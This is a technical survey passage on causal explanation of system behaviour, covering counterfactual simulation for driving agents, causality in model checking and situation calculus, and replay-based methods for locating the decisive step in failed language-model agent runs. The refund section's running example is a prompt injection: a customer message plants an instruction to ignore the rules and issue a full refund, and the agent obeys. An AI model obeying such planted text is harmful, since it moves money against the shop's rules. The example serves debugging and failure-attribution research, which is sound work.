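*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that first appeared in 2025. AXIS uses a language model to carry on a conversation and decide which other vehicles are relevant. A template can list causes, but it can't do either of these things. Conventional planning programs control the vehicles, and the language model explains what one of the vehicles did.

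A user asks, for example, why vehicle 0 changed lanes. The language model receives a text description of the traffic and then chooses one of four commands for a driving simulator:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| add | places a new vehicle on the road, with a destination |
| remove | takes a vehicle out from the start |
| whatif | makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre at a chosen time |
| what | reports what a vehicle is doing at a chosen time |

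The simulator runs the changed scene, with the other vehicles reacting according to their own policies, and returns the result as text. The model writes a provisional explanation and may issue another command, for up to ten rounds. It then writes a final explanation based on everything it has learned. AXIS does not try to infer the chance factors of the original run, so its simulations are fresh re-runs, not same-chance counterfactuals.

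In one test scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, so vehicle 0 moves to the left lane to avoid braking. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space. With AXIS, the same model correctly explained that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid being slowed down by vehicle 1, and that vehicle 2 was not the main cause.

### Marks from a model, not from people

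Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Traffic behaved normally in five, another vehicle behaved irrationally in two, and vehicles were hidden from view in three. Five language models wrote explanations for up to three questions per scenario, once from the description alone and once with AXIS.

No people rated the results. Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, acted as the judge. It gave each explanation marks from 1 to 5 for how satisfying, complete, detailed and trustworthy it seemed, which the researchers combined into a preference score. It also gave a mark from 1 to 5 for how well the explanation matched one written by the researchers. Finally, it tried to predict the vehicle's goal and next action with the help of the explanation. The table gives each result without and with AXIS:

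| Model | Correctness | Preference | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

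The correctness mark rose for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. This is encouraging, but the standard errors are between 0.22 and 0.34, so several of the gains could be noise. The comparison also favours AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues used the explanation from the round with the best combination of preference and correctness marks, while the model without AXIS had a single attempt. They had also used the judge's correctness marks on three of the ten scenarios to decide what information to put in the prompts.

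The prediction results are mixed. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/22, which suggests 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's gain of 0.14 would be three questions. A poor explanation can also lead to worse predictions than no explanation. With no explanation, the judge predicted the goal with an accuracy of 0.56 and the next action with an accuracy of 0.53, but Llama's explanations without the simulator reduced its accuracy on the next action to 0.27.

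AXIS did worst where the traffic was unusual. When another driver behaved irrationally, the language models mostly ignored the behavior and never used a command that would force a vehicle to act irrationally. When vehicles were hidden, the models either missed them or treated every other vehicle as hidden. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Preferred explanations and true ones

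An explanation that people prefer is not necessarily true of the system. In the first user study, participants ranked a heuristic explanation above causal explanations from rewards and probabilities, even though only the causal ones had to pass a formal test against the planner. Similarly, AXIS's marks for correctness rose while its marks for preference fell for three of the five models. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the judge often took off marks because an explanation left out exact times and distances, which people might not want.

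People who watch a clip cannot check an explanation against the planner. Two cars might stop behind the same truck for different reasons. One stops because its planner heavily penalises near misses. The other has no such penalty and stops because its planner predicts that the truck will move sooner than it does. The cars look the same from the back seat, and a passenger in either might be satisfied to hear that overtaking was too dangerous, even though that explanation is true only of the first car.

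To check a supposed cause, one has to change it and run the planner again. Mean RESP does this for every cause it reports, so its results are as accurate as its causal model of the planner. This guarantee is weaker for a planner with no fixed horizon, because the method then tests a simplified copy. AXIS also tests causes by changing the scene, but a language model writes the final text and can misread the results or add an untested cause. Gyevnár and colleagues compared that text with their own account of each scenario. A stricter test would remove each cause named in the text from the simulation and check whether the vehicle still does the same thing.

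## A recorded fault in a specified system: causes that unfold over time

Engineers who design chips and control software often write down what the system must do before they test it. A program called a model checker then searches the system's possible runs for one that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a trace that lists the value of every signal at every step. The engineer now has far more information than the passenger behind the truck had, including the system's rules, the requirement and a record of the violation, but she still has to work out what caused it.

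Researchers have proposed three kinds of cause for a recorded fault: the signal values that broke the requirement, a pattern of inputs over time, or the action that brought about the violation.

### Red dots on a trace

The simplest approach is to mark points on the trace as causes. In *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009) look for causes among pairs of a step and a signal, such as "status_valid at step 12". They write requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means p holds at every step, F p means p holds at some step, and p U q means q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

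A pair is a cause if the violation depends on its value, possibly after changes to other pairs. This is Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition, so the contingency may include values that never occurred. Three of their examples show how it works:

| Requirement | Trace | Causes of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p is true at steps 0 and 1, false at 2 and 3, then true | p at step 2 |
| G (a and b and c) | a, b and c are always false | a, b and c at step 0 |
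| F p | p is always false | p at every step |

In the first example, p at step 3 is not a cause because the analysis stops at the first step where the trace is certain to violate the requirement. Beer and colleagues use this cut-off to handle a later violation that an earlier one has preempted. In the second example, no single change would repair step 0, but if b and c were true, the violation would depend on a. Halpern's 2015 definition would instead count the three values together as one cause, as it does with the match and the lightning.

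Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so Beer and colleagues use an approximation that takes time proportional to the length of the trace and the size of the requirement. IBM's model checker RuleBase PE displays the results as red dots. In one example, where the requirement involves six signals, the dots point to cycle 12 of a trace that continues well past the failure. Beer and colleagues say that the dots make counterexamples much quicker to understand, but they base this on experience with users rather than a measured comparison.

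The approximation can also mark points that the exact method would leave out. Suppose the requirement is a U (b U c), a is true at step 0, and every other value at steps 0 and 1 is false. The algorithm puts a dot on b at step 0. Beer and colleagues say that this is not a cause, but it is one under the literal wording of their 2009 definition, because the violation would depend on b at step 0 if a were false at step 0 and c were true at step 1. To exclude b at step 0, the definition would have to forbid contingencies that change a correct value, such as a at step 0, to an incorrect one.

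The method doesn't use the design of the circuit. It treats the signal values as independent inputs, much as ReX treats pixels, so changing a signal at step 3 doesn't change step 4. The dots show where the trace breaks the requirement, but the designer still has to find out why the circuit produced those values.

### A request that keeps recurring

The third example above has infinitely many causes, so listing them would not help an engineer. Such cases are common in reactive systems, which respond to their surroundings for as long as they run. *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues) therefore treats the cause as a property of the whole input sequence and the effect as a property of the outputs.

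The main example is an arbiter, a program that gives two clients turns at a shared resource. It should grant access to a client that requests it, but a badly designed arbiter might alternate between the clients and ignore their requests. If the requests happen to alternate too, the trace looks correct. To test whether a request by client 1 caused its grant, we take the closest input sequence in which client 1 never makes a request and client 0's requests are unchanged. The alternating arbiter still grants access to client 1, so the request was not a cause. A correct arbiter would not grant client 1 access on this sequence, so in that case the request was a cause.

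Infinite traces create a further difficulty, because an effect may have no cause under Halpern's definition. Suppose client 1 makes a request at every step forever and keeps receiving grants. The grants would stop recurring only if the requests stopped at some point. Removing every request after the tenth would be enough, but removing every request after the eleventh changes less, and removing those after the twelfth changes less still. There is no smallest set of changes, so none satisfies AC3, Halpern's minimality condition. A single property, "client 1 keeps making requests", describes the cause briefly.

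Coenen and colleagues solve the problem with a measure of distance between traces that fits the property in question, so that closest alternatives exist. A property C of the inputs is then a cause of a property E of the outputs if:

- **PC1.** C and E both hold on the actual trace.
- **PC2.** For every closest input sequence that violates C, there is a contingency under which E fails.
- **PC3.** No stronger property, meaning one that fewer input sequences satisfy, meets PC1 and PC2.

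PC2 requires that every closest alternative can remove the effect, whereas Halpern's AC2 requires only one alternative that does. A single successful alternative, such as the right 100-digit code in the bomb example, would not satisfy PC2 if wrong codes were just as close. Coenen and colleagues acknowledge that, under PC3, some effects have no cause because every candidate has a stronger one that also works.

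They also prove that checking a system's traces one at a time cannot determine whether something is a cause. In a small example system, an output e always appears. A larger system has all the same traces, plus some in which an input a prevents e. On the same recorded trace, the absence of a is a cause of e in the larger system but not in the smaller one. If every trace of the larger system meets a condition, so does every trace of the smaller one, so no condition on single traces can express that the absence of a is a cause. An engineer therefore can't tell whether something was a cause from a log of the run alone, because that depends on what else the system could have done.

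The procedure of Coenen and colleagues checks a cause that the user proposes. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that constructs the cause. The difficulty of checking depends on how the distance between runs is measured. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) shows that checking a proposed set of states takes polynomial time when the distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run into another.

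*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) applies temporal causes to a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at every step and the first bid wins. Bidder 2 wins by bidding at the second step, one step before Bidder 1 bids. With the other bids held fixed, the cause of Bidder 1's loss is that Bidder 1 did not bid at the first or second step. (A bid at the second step would have tied with Bidder 2's and might have won.) But if Bidder 1 can't see the other bids, this run looks the same as one where Bidder 2 bid at the first step, and the cause in that run is only that Bidder 1 did not bid at the first step. Bidder 1 then can't know the cause of the loss unless the auction reveals something about when the others bid, which they may want to keep private.

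### Unfolding a finite run into a causal model

Coenen and colleagues also use the arbiter to illustrate preemption. Client 1 makes requests at steps 0 and 1. The arbiter grants the first at step 1 and ignores the second because it is busy. Did the first request cause client 1 to receive a grant at some point?

| | Request at step 0 | Request at step 1 | Grant at step 1 | Grant at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
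| What happened | yes | yes | yes | no |
| First request removed | no | yes | no | yes |
| First request removed, arbiter idle at step 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| Second request removed | yes | no | yes | no |

Without the first request, the arbiter would have granted the second one a step later, so the first request fails the but-for test. The contingency puts the arbiter back in the idle state it was actually in at step 2. No grant then occurs, so the first request is a cause. The second request corresponds to Billy's throw, and the arbiter's idle state corresponds to his rock not hitting the bottle. Describing the effect as a grant at step 1 gives the same verdict more simply, because the first request then passes the but-for test without a contingency.

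The resemblance to Suzy and Billy is expected, because one can unfold any finite run of a system with known rules into an ordinary structural causal model, as Triantafyllou and colleagues did with the card game and the sepsis treatment. Each variable gets a separate copy for every step, so the model has no cycles even if the system returns to the same state, as the arbiter does when it becomes idle again. Halpern's definition then applies unchanged.

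Contingencies work in much the same way for real-time requirements, where exact times matter. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024), one component performs the same action twice. The but-for test counts both actions together as the cause. A contingency can cancel the effect of the second action, so the actual cause is the first action alone.

Unfolding a long run produces a large model, and an endless run would need infinitely many variables. Coenen and colleagues object to structural causal models because applying them directly to an endless run can produce an infinite list of causes. Beer and colleagues don't raise this objection and use Halpern and Pearl's definition almost as it stands, simplified for signals with two values.

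### The action that achieved the effect

A different approach uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing histories of actions. An engineer writes rules for when each action is possible and what it changes, and a history is a sequence of actions that follows these rules. Batusov and Soutchanski proposed a definition of actual cause in this language in 2018, and Khan and Lespérance developed it further in 2021. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) summarises the later version.

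The effect must be false at the start of the history and true at the end. Its primary cause is the action that made it true, after which it stayed true. Any earlier action that made the primary cause possible, or created the conditions for it to have its effect, is also a cause. The same rule then applies to each of these earlier causes, back towards the start of the history.

Suppose a nuclear power plant has the following history, and we want to know why its cooling system is broken at the end:

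| Position | Action | Cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | staff measure radiation | no |
| 1 | the cooling system fails | indirect |
| 2 | staff repair it | indirect |
| 3 | staff measure radiation | no |
| 4 | the cooling system fails | primary |
| 5 | staff measure radiation | no |

The repair is a cause because, under the rules, a cooling system that is already broken can't fail again. The first failure is also a cause, because staff can't repair a system that works. Counting a repair among the causes of a breakdown is odd, and the repair would not pass the but-for test, because without it the cooling system would have stayed broken after the first failure.

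The definition handles ordinary preemption easily, without contingencies. Suzy's rock changes the bottle from intact to broken. Billy's rock arrives later and changes nothing, so it is not the cause. The definition assumes that actions happen one at a time, so it can't represent a match and a lightning bolt that start a fire at the same moment.

Khan and colleagues prefer this language to structural equations because, they say, Halpern and Pearl's approach fails on some examples and structural equations are too limited in what they can express. They find it unclear how structural equations would represent the order of events, dependencies between events, and changes that don't last. Unfolding a run answers part of this, since variables with time steps record the order. But the modeller has to work out the equations for every step, whereas the situation calculus has general rules for when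 an action is possible.

### A core that overheats

In an unfolded run or a history of discrete actions, the effect appears as soon as something causes it. But a temperature may take time to reach a dangerous level, and irrelevant actions can happen in the meantime. Khan and colleagues extend the definition to such cases. In their example, again a power plant, the effect to explain is a core temperature of at least 1,000 degrees. The core heats by 35 degrees per second if only the pipe has ruptured, 55 if only the cooling system has failed, and 100 if both have happened.

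| Time in seconds | Event | Core temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | the pipe ruptures | −50 |
| 15 | the cooling system fails | 300 |
| 20 | staff measure radiation | 800 |
| 26 | staff repair the pipe | 1,400 |

The core reached 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The last action before that was the radiation measurement, which did not contribute to the heating. Under the extended definition, the primary cause is instead the action that brought about the condition heating the core when it passed 1,000 degrees. That condition was the combination of a ruptured pipe and a failed cooling system. The cooling failure completed the combination, so it is the primary cause.

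The rupture contributed too, but Khan and colleagues leave indirect causes of continuous effects for later work. By their figures, both the rupture and the cooling failure pass the but-for test, because after 26 seconds the core would have been at 555 degrees with the cooling failure alone and 685 with the rupture alone. If the two events had happened in the opposite order, the rupture would have been the primary cause. The primary cause is therefore the last contribution needed, which may not be the largest or the most blameworthy.

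Continuous change also makes preemption harder to handle, because the backup cause can come before the actual one. Suppose that staff had repaired the pipe at 40 seconds instead of 26. The cooling failure would still be the primary cause, but without it the rupture alone would have heated the core to 1,000 degrees by 35 seconds. Khan and colleagues deal with such cases by repeating a modified but-for test:

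1. Replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing.
2. Check whether the effect still occurs and now has a new primary cause.
3. If so, replace that one too, and continue until no primary cause is left.

They prove that the effect is then absent or the history has become impossible under the rules, provided nothing was heating the core at the start. They don't claim that this proves their definition correct, and they point out that a definition that always named the last action in the history would pass the same test.

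### Causing an outcome and being able to prevent it

When several agents act at once, an agent can contribute to an outcome it could not have prevented, or fail to prevent one it did nothing to cause. In 2025, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance extended the situation-calculus approach to games with simultaneous moves. According to Khan and colleagues, "causal responsibility" in this work means an agent's actual contribution to the outcome. Other researchers use the term for what is better called strategic responsibility. Roughly, an agent has strategic responsibility for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

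In the Dutch auction, Bidder 1's failure to bid early is a cause of the loss. But Bidder 1 is not strategically responsible for the loss, because Bidder 1 had no strategy that guaranteed a win. Someone else could also have bid at the first step and won the tie.

The reverse can happen in the power plant. Suppose an operator could have repaired the cooling system at 16 seconds but did nothing. If she had repaired it, the core would have been at 750 degrees after 26 seconds, so she could have prevented the overheating if nothing else broke. Yet the situation-calculus definition doesn't count her inaction as a cause, because only actions in the history can be causes. A structural causal model with a variable for whether she repairs the system would count it as a but-for cause. An investigator who looks for causes only among recorded actions will miss such omissions and has to ask separately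 who could have intervened.

### Finding causes when transitions are random

In the power plant, the same actions always have the same results. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) look for causes in systems where noise affects the next state. They model such a system as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each possible next state, and exclude chains with loops. Their definition of a cause comes from the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn, who adapted Halpern and Pearl's definition to probabilities. Roughly, the effect must be more probable with the cause than without it when a chosen set of other facts is held fixed.

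In one example, a car has to climb out of a valley within a time limit. After the first step, noise puts it in one of two states with equal probability. From the slower state it fails with probability 0.69, and from the faster one with probability 0.3. The probability that the car enters the slower state and then fails is 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345, and the probability that it enters the faster state and then fails is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Since the first probability is higher, Rafieioskouei and colleagues count the slower state as a cause of failure.

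This calculation compares shares of all runs, not failure rates. If the car entered the slower state in only one run in ten, the figures would be 0.069 and 0.27, and the slower state would no longer be a cause, although it would be just as dangerous. The formula actually given to the solver is further from the intended meaning because it counts every run that reaches the slower state while failure is still possible, which gives 0.5 instead of 0.345. A state that rarely leads to failure could therefore count as a cause because most runs pass through it.

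The solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. It is slow on large models, so Rafieioskouei and colleagues first group similar states together and work with the lowest and highest failure probabilities in each group. Any cause they find in this smaller model is provably also a cause in the full one. If they find none, they split one of the groups and search again.

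They tested this on the car, a lunar lander and an autopilot for a simulated F-16 fighter jet. The times below are for the largest model in each case, averaged over ten runs, with the faster of two rules for choosing which group to split:

| Case | States | Full model | Grouped states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 s | 9.9 s |
| F-16, reaching a set speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
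| F-16, reaching a set altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

Grouping saved a great deal of time on large models but sometimes took longer than the direct search on small ones. Solving time depends on the number of steps as well as the number of states. The solver needed far more time for the F-16 models, which have longer runs with fewer branches, than for larger models of the lander.

In one F-16 scenario, the aircraft climbs from 1,000 feet and should level off near 1,400. The method identifies as a cause a state with an altitude of 1,293 feet, a speed of 610, a particular attitude and a load of −1.4 g. Every run that reaches this state fails by exceeding the g-force limit. Rafieioskouei and colleagues explain that turbulence had made the aircraft climb too far and the autopilot corrected too sharply. That explanation is much more useful to an engineer than the list of values, but the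 researchers reached it by examining the run themselves. Engineers can also learn little about real aircraft from these causes, because the original simulators are deterministic and the researchers added noise with randomly generated probabilities.

The "actual world" in this definition is a tree of possible runs, not one recorded flight. The method can therefore identify states that make failure more likely, but it can't show whether a particular flight that passed through such a state and failed would have succeeded if it had avoided that state. Showing this would require a same-chance counterfactual, which holds the turbulence of that flight fixed.

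## A support agent that issues a refund: finding the decisive step by running the agent again

A customer sends an online shop a message containing a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The shop's language-model agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. The developers have a complete record of the run and want to know which step to fix.

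Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, argues that the tool call that moved the money was not the decisive step, because it only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier. Shah's tool looks for the decisive step by changing one step and running the agent again from there. Unlike the car's planner, a language model has no short list of rewards and probabilities to inspect, but anyone who can call the model can give it a changed history and see what it does.

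### Five ways to change a run

Shah describes the run as a structural causal model. At each step the agent has a state, which contains its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and every message so far. The language model is the policy, and it samples an action with probabilities that depend on the state. The tool then returns an observation, which becomes part of the next state. When the run ends, a user-supplied function scores the outcome, for example 1 for an improper refund and 0 otherwise.

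The tool offers five interventions at a chosen step:

| Intervention | What it changes | Example in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | draws the action again from the same policy | the agent decides again whether to refund |
| do_action | forces a chosen action | the agent refuses the refund |
| do_observation | replaces a tool's result | the order lookup returns "already refunded" |
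| do_context | edits the history | the planted instruction disappears |
| do_policy | switches to another model from this step on | a different model makes the decision |

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions afresh.

Shah searches for the decisive step with do_resample, which redraws the agent's decision from the same position under the same policy, so only chance can change it. This intervention is unusual because it doesn't set anything to a chosen value. It can find steps where the agent might easily have acted differently, but not mistakes that the agent makes every time. If the model always follows the planted instruction, redrawing its decision never prevents the refund, so do_resample shows no effect at any step. Deleting the instruction with do_context would reveal the cause.

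### What a fresh re-run measures

One re-run proves little when the agent acts at random. The tool therefore keeps the recorded actions before step k, redraws step k, lets the agent continue to the end, and repeats this many times. For a run that failed, the effect of step k is

effect(k) = 1 − (share of re-runs from step k that fail)

and the tool reports it with a confidence interval.

These re-runs draw new random numbers instead of reusing the original run's, as a same-chance counterfactual would, so they show how often an agent in this position goes on to fail. Shah notes that using the same random numbers in both versions of the run could isolate a step's direct effect. This is hard with a language model because once the two histories differ, the model assigns different probabilities to its next words, and the same random number can pick an unrelated continuation.

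Rerunning the agent from one step can credit that step with the effect of a later one. Suppose the agent greets the customer at step 0 and decides about the refund at step 1, and only the decision affects whether the run fails. A redrawn decision is wrong with probability 0.3, so redrawing from step 1 lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3. Redrawing from step 0 lowers it by the same amount, because the agent then makes the decision again too. Both steps therefore have a measured effect of 0.7. In a same-chance counterfactual, a different greeting would leave the decision unchanged and have no effect.

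### Two steps that both have to go wrong

To check the tool against a known answer, Shah built a synthetic model in which the run fails only if steps 0 and 1 both go wrong. If either step is redrawn, it goes wrong with probability 0.3, whatever the other step did. Step 2 does not affect whether the run fails. In the recorded run, steps 0 and 1 both went wrong.

| Held at the recorded action | Redrawn | Probability of failure |
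|---|---|---|
| steps 0 and 1 | neither | 1 |
| step 0 | step 1 | 0.3 |
| step 1 | step 0 | 0.3 |
| neither | steps 0 and 1 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

Redrawing from step 0 replaces both actions, so its effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Redrawing from step 1 has an effect of 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. These add up to 1.61, although redrawing the whole run lowers the probability of failure by only 0.91. The effect of step 0 already includes the benefit of redrawing step 1, so the sum counts that benefit twice.

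The Shapley value avoids the double counting. It starts with both steps redrawn, holds them at their recorded actions one at a time, and averages each step's effect over the two possible orders. Holding step 0 raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3 if it comes first, a change of 0.21, and from 0.3 to 1 if it comes second, a change of 0.70. The average is 0.455. Step 1 also gets 0.455, so the two values add up to 0.91. Shah's tool, which samples orders instead of trying them all, estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Its total was 0.909, so it must also have given about 0.02 to step 2, presumably because of sampling error.

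The Shapley calculation requires the third row of the table, where the tool redraws step 0 but holds step 1 at its recorded action. This is harmless in the synthetic model, where the steps don't influence each other. In the refund case, that row would include runs in which the agent decides to refuse the refund and then pays it anyway. The same problem came up in the puzzle of the assassin and the bodyguard.

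### The last chance to save the run

Shah's other solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, deciding again no longer helps. In the greeting example, the rule correctly selects the decision.

In the two-step test, the rule selects only step 1, the later step. Both steps contributed equally to the failure, and each is a but-for cause, since the run would have succeeded if either had gone right. They differ only in timing, so if the same two mistakes had happened in the opposite order, the rule would have selected the other one.

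The result also changes if either mistake is enough to make the run fail. Suppose again that both steps went wrong. If we redraw step 1, the run still fails because of the mistake at step 0. Redrawing from step 0 lowers the probability of failure to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The rule therefore selects step 0 alone, while each step's Shapley value is 0.245. Halpern's definition would count the two mistakes together as one cause, as with the match and the lightning.

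So the rule finds the last point at which the outcome was still open, but not necessarily everything that caused the failure. Knowing this point helps a developer see where a final check could have stopped the payment.

Even that answer can depend on the number of re-runs. Suppose the agent has decided on a refund but fails to issue it 10% of the time when the payment call is resampled. With ten re-runs, the confidence interval will probably include zero, and the rule will select the decision. With several hundred, the interval will exclude zero, and the rule will select the payment call, the answer Shah set out to avoid. Requiring a minimum effect size would help, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

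Some real failures may have no clear point of commitment. *Before the Fall* reports a related search for the shortest opening part of a failed run that still leads to failure on replay. The agents used small language models on tasks such as refunds, calendars and files. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point of commitment after the start of the run, 5 were failures from the beginning, and 7 were too unstable to classify.

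### A compensation claim with 44 steps

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, study a real model that handles refunds in a simulated shop. They collected 62 failed runs and asked other language models to pick one step in each and suggest a different action for it. They then restored the shop to its state before that step, substituted the new action, and let the original agent continue from there five times.

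They compared each result with a placebo, in which they repeated the agent's own action at the same step and then let the agent continue. A placebo at step 42 therefore resamples the run from step 43 onward.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The only fault that the automatic check found was a missing or incomplete email, which the agent had sent at step 43 of 44. The models' suggestions had very different results:

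| Step | Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | look up a particular order | 1 or 3 of 5, depending on the order | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5, depending on the email | 1 of 5 |

The placebo results are consistent with the point-of-commitment rule. The agent succeeded three times out of five when it wrote the email again, and once when it had already sent the faulty email.

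The placebo at step 34 is more surprising, since the agent wrote a new email in those runs too but never succeeded. The likely reason is that it also had to work out the refunds again, which the recorded run had got right. In Shah's two-step test, redrawing from an earlier step can only help because both recorded steps are mistakes, but in a real run it can also discard correct work. Five continuations are too few to be sure that this explains the difference.

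Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agents tended to repeat. When an agent continued from its first irreversible action without correction, it succeeded only 3.5 per cent of the time on average. Redrawing from that point would therefore show almost no effect, even in runs that a single well-chosen replacement can rescue. This is the limitation of do_resample described earlier. When agents continued from a randomly chosen step, however, they succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time without correction, so a successful re-run after a correction doesn't by itself show that the correction helped.

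### CausalFlow: can any replacement rescue the run?

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replace a step with a corrected version instead of redrawing it. A language model sees the failed step, what came before it and a description of the failure, and proposes K small corrections. For each one, CausalFlow works out the later steps again and checks the result. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is

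CRS = 1 if at least one of the K replacements leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

Among the replacements that work, CausalFlow picks the one that changes the fewest words. Bonagiri and colleagues set K to 3 and tested the method on four benchmarks. They compared it with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, two methods in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired by CausalFlow | Better of the two other methods | How CausalFlow checked repairs |
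|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | 21.3% | a model's prediction |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | 80.3% | running the program |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | 17.3% | a model's prediction |
| MedBrowseComp (medical questions with web searches) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | 6.7% | a model's prediction |

In total, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 per cent. The published counts for MBPP are slightly inconsistent, since the 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems. CausalFlow did worse than Self-Refine on MBPP, though its corrections there were smaller.

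The last column matters because MBPP is the only benchmark where CausalFlow ran the corrected program to see whether it worked. For the other 354 repairs, almost two thirds of the total, a language model judged how the corrected run would turn out. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 of these repairs by hand on each of the two web-search benchmarks. Excluding unclear cases, they confirmed 91 per cent on SealQA Hard and 86 per cent on MedBrowseComp, which lowers the repair rates to 19.9 and 38.4 per cent. They report no such check for GSM8K.

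The model that proposes corrections also sees the right answer to the task, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 63 to 41 per cent on SealQA Hard and by 6 percentage points on MedBrowseComp, but didn't fall on the other two benchmarks. The published prompts for Self-Refine and Self-Reflection don't include the right answer, so CausalFlow's small lead on SealQA Hard may come from seeing the answer rather than from finding the right step.

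The GSM8K result also calls for caution. CausalFlow needs the agent to write its work in labelled steps, which lowered its initial accuracy to 75.0 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent for a model that answered freely. The repairs only brought it back to 88.1 per cent.

### What the score gives credit for

CRS takes the best result of K proposals, so extra proposals can raise it but never lower it. If each proposal has a one-in-ten chance of rescuing the run, the same step gets credit 10 per cent of the time with one proposal, 27 per cent with three and 65 per cent with ten. Adding alternatives can likewise only make Halpern's AC2 easier to satisfy, as the ticking bomb example showed. Showing the correct answer to the model that proposes the alternatives is rather like giving the man in the room the 100-digit code.

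A step can also get credit by luck. If an agent has a 27.7 per cent chance of recovering without help, the average from random steps in the simulated shop, then three attempts that correct nothing will include at least one success 62 per cent of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues did not run a placebo, so we can't tell how many of CausalFlow's repairs would have happened anyway. This is a problem when later steps involve chance, but hardly at all when a fixed program is run against its tests.

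A step can also be blamed for an error in an earlier step. Suppose an agent calculates 12 × 4 = 46 and then adds 5 to get 51. The addition is correct, but replacing it with "48 + 5 = 53" corrects the answer, so both steps score 1. The addition's score is defensible as a statement about causes, because the wrong total did lead to the wrong answer, but it is misleading as a guide to where the agent went wrong.

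Bonagiri and colleagues write that in most repaired runs only one or two steps score 1. One of their additional tests suggests that this isn't true of GSM8K. In 100 failed runs, with five proposed replacements for each step, 615 of 825 steps, or about six per run, had at least two that succeeded. They also report that 68 to 84 per cent of the steps that CausalFlow flagged were correct. But they count a flagged step as correct if replacing it can rescue the run, which is the same test CausalFlow uses to flag steps.

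Canale and Soulis discuss the same ambiguity. If an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step may fix the outcome. They accept either answer, because an operator mainly wants a correction that works. They add that a study of why agents fail would also need labels for where each failure began.

### Using a successful repair as evidence

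In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the repair to improve the diagnosis of silent failures, where the agent finishes normally but its result is wrong. REFLECT picks a suspect step, writes a patch for that diagnosis and replays the run. If the new run succeeds, the method compares it with the failed run before deciding which step to blame. Lin and colleagues report the highest accuracy on four benchmarks among methods that use the same model to inspect the runs, with the largest gains where agents call tools in a structured way. Accuracy here means finding the step labeled as the error, and such labels have their own problems.

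REFLECT patches a run by inserting a repair message into the recorded conversation, according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026). It also has two controls that CausalFlow lacks. A placebo message helps rule out lucky recoveries, and a patch at the wrong step helps rule out messages that would help anywhere. The comparison between the main replays and the controls isn't perfectly even, because the main replays use the model's least random setting and the controls use a slightly more random one. The controls also can't distinguish the step where the error began from a later step where a good message could still correct it.

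### Restoring the run

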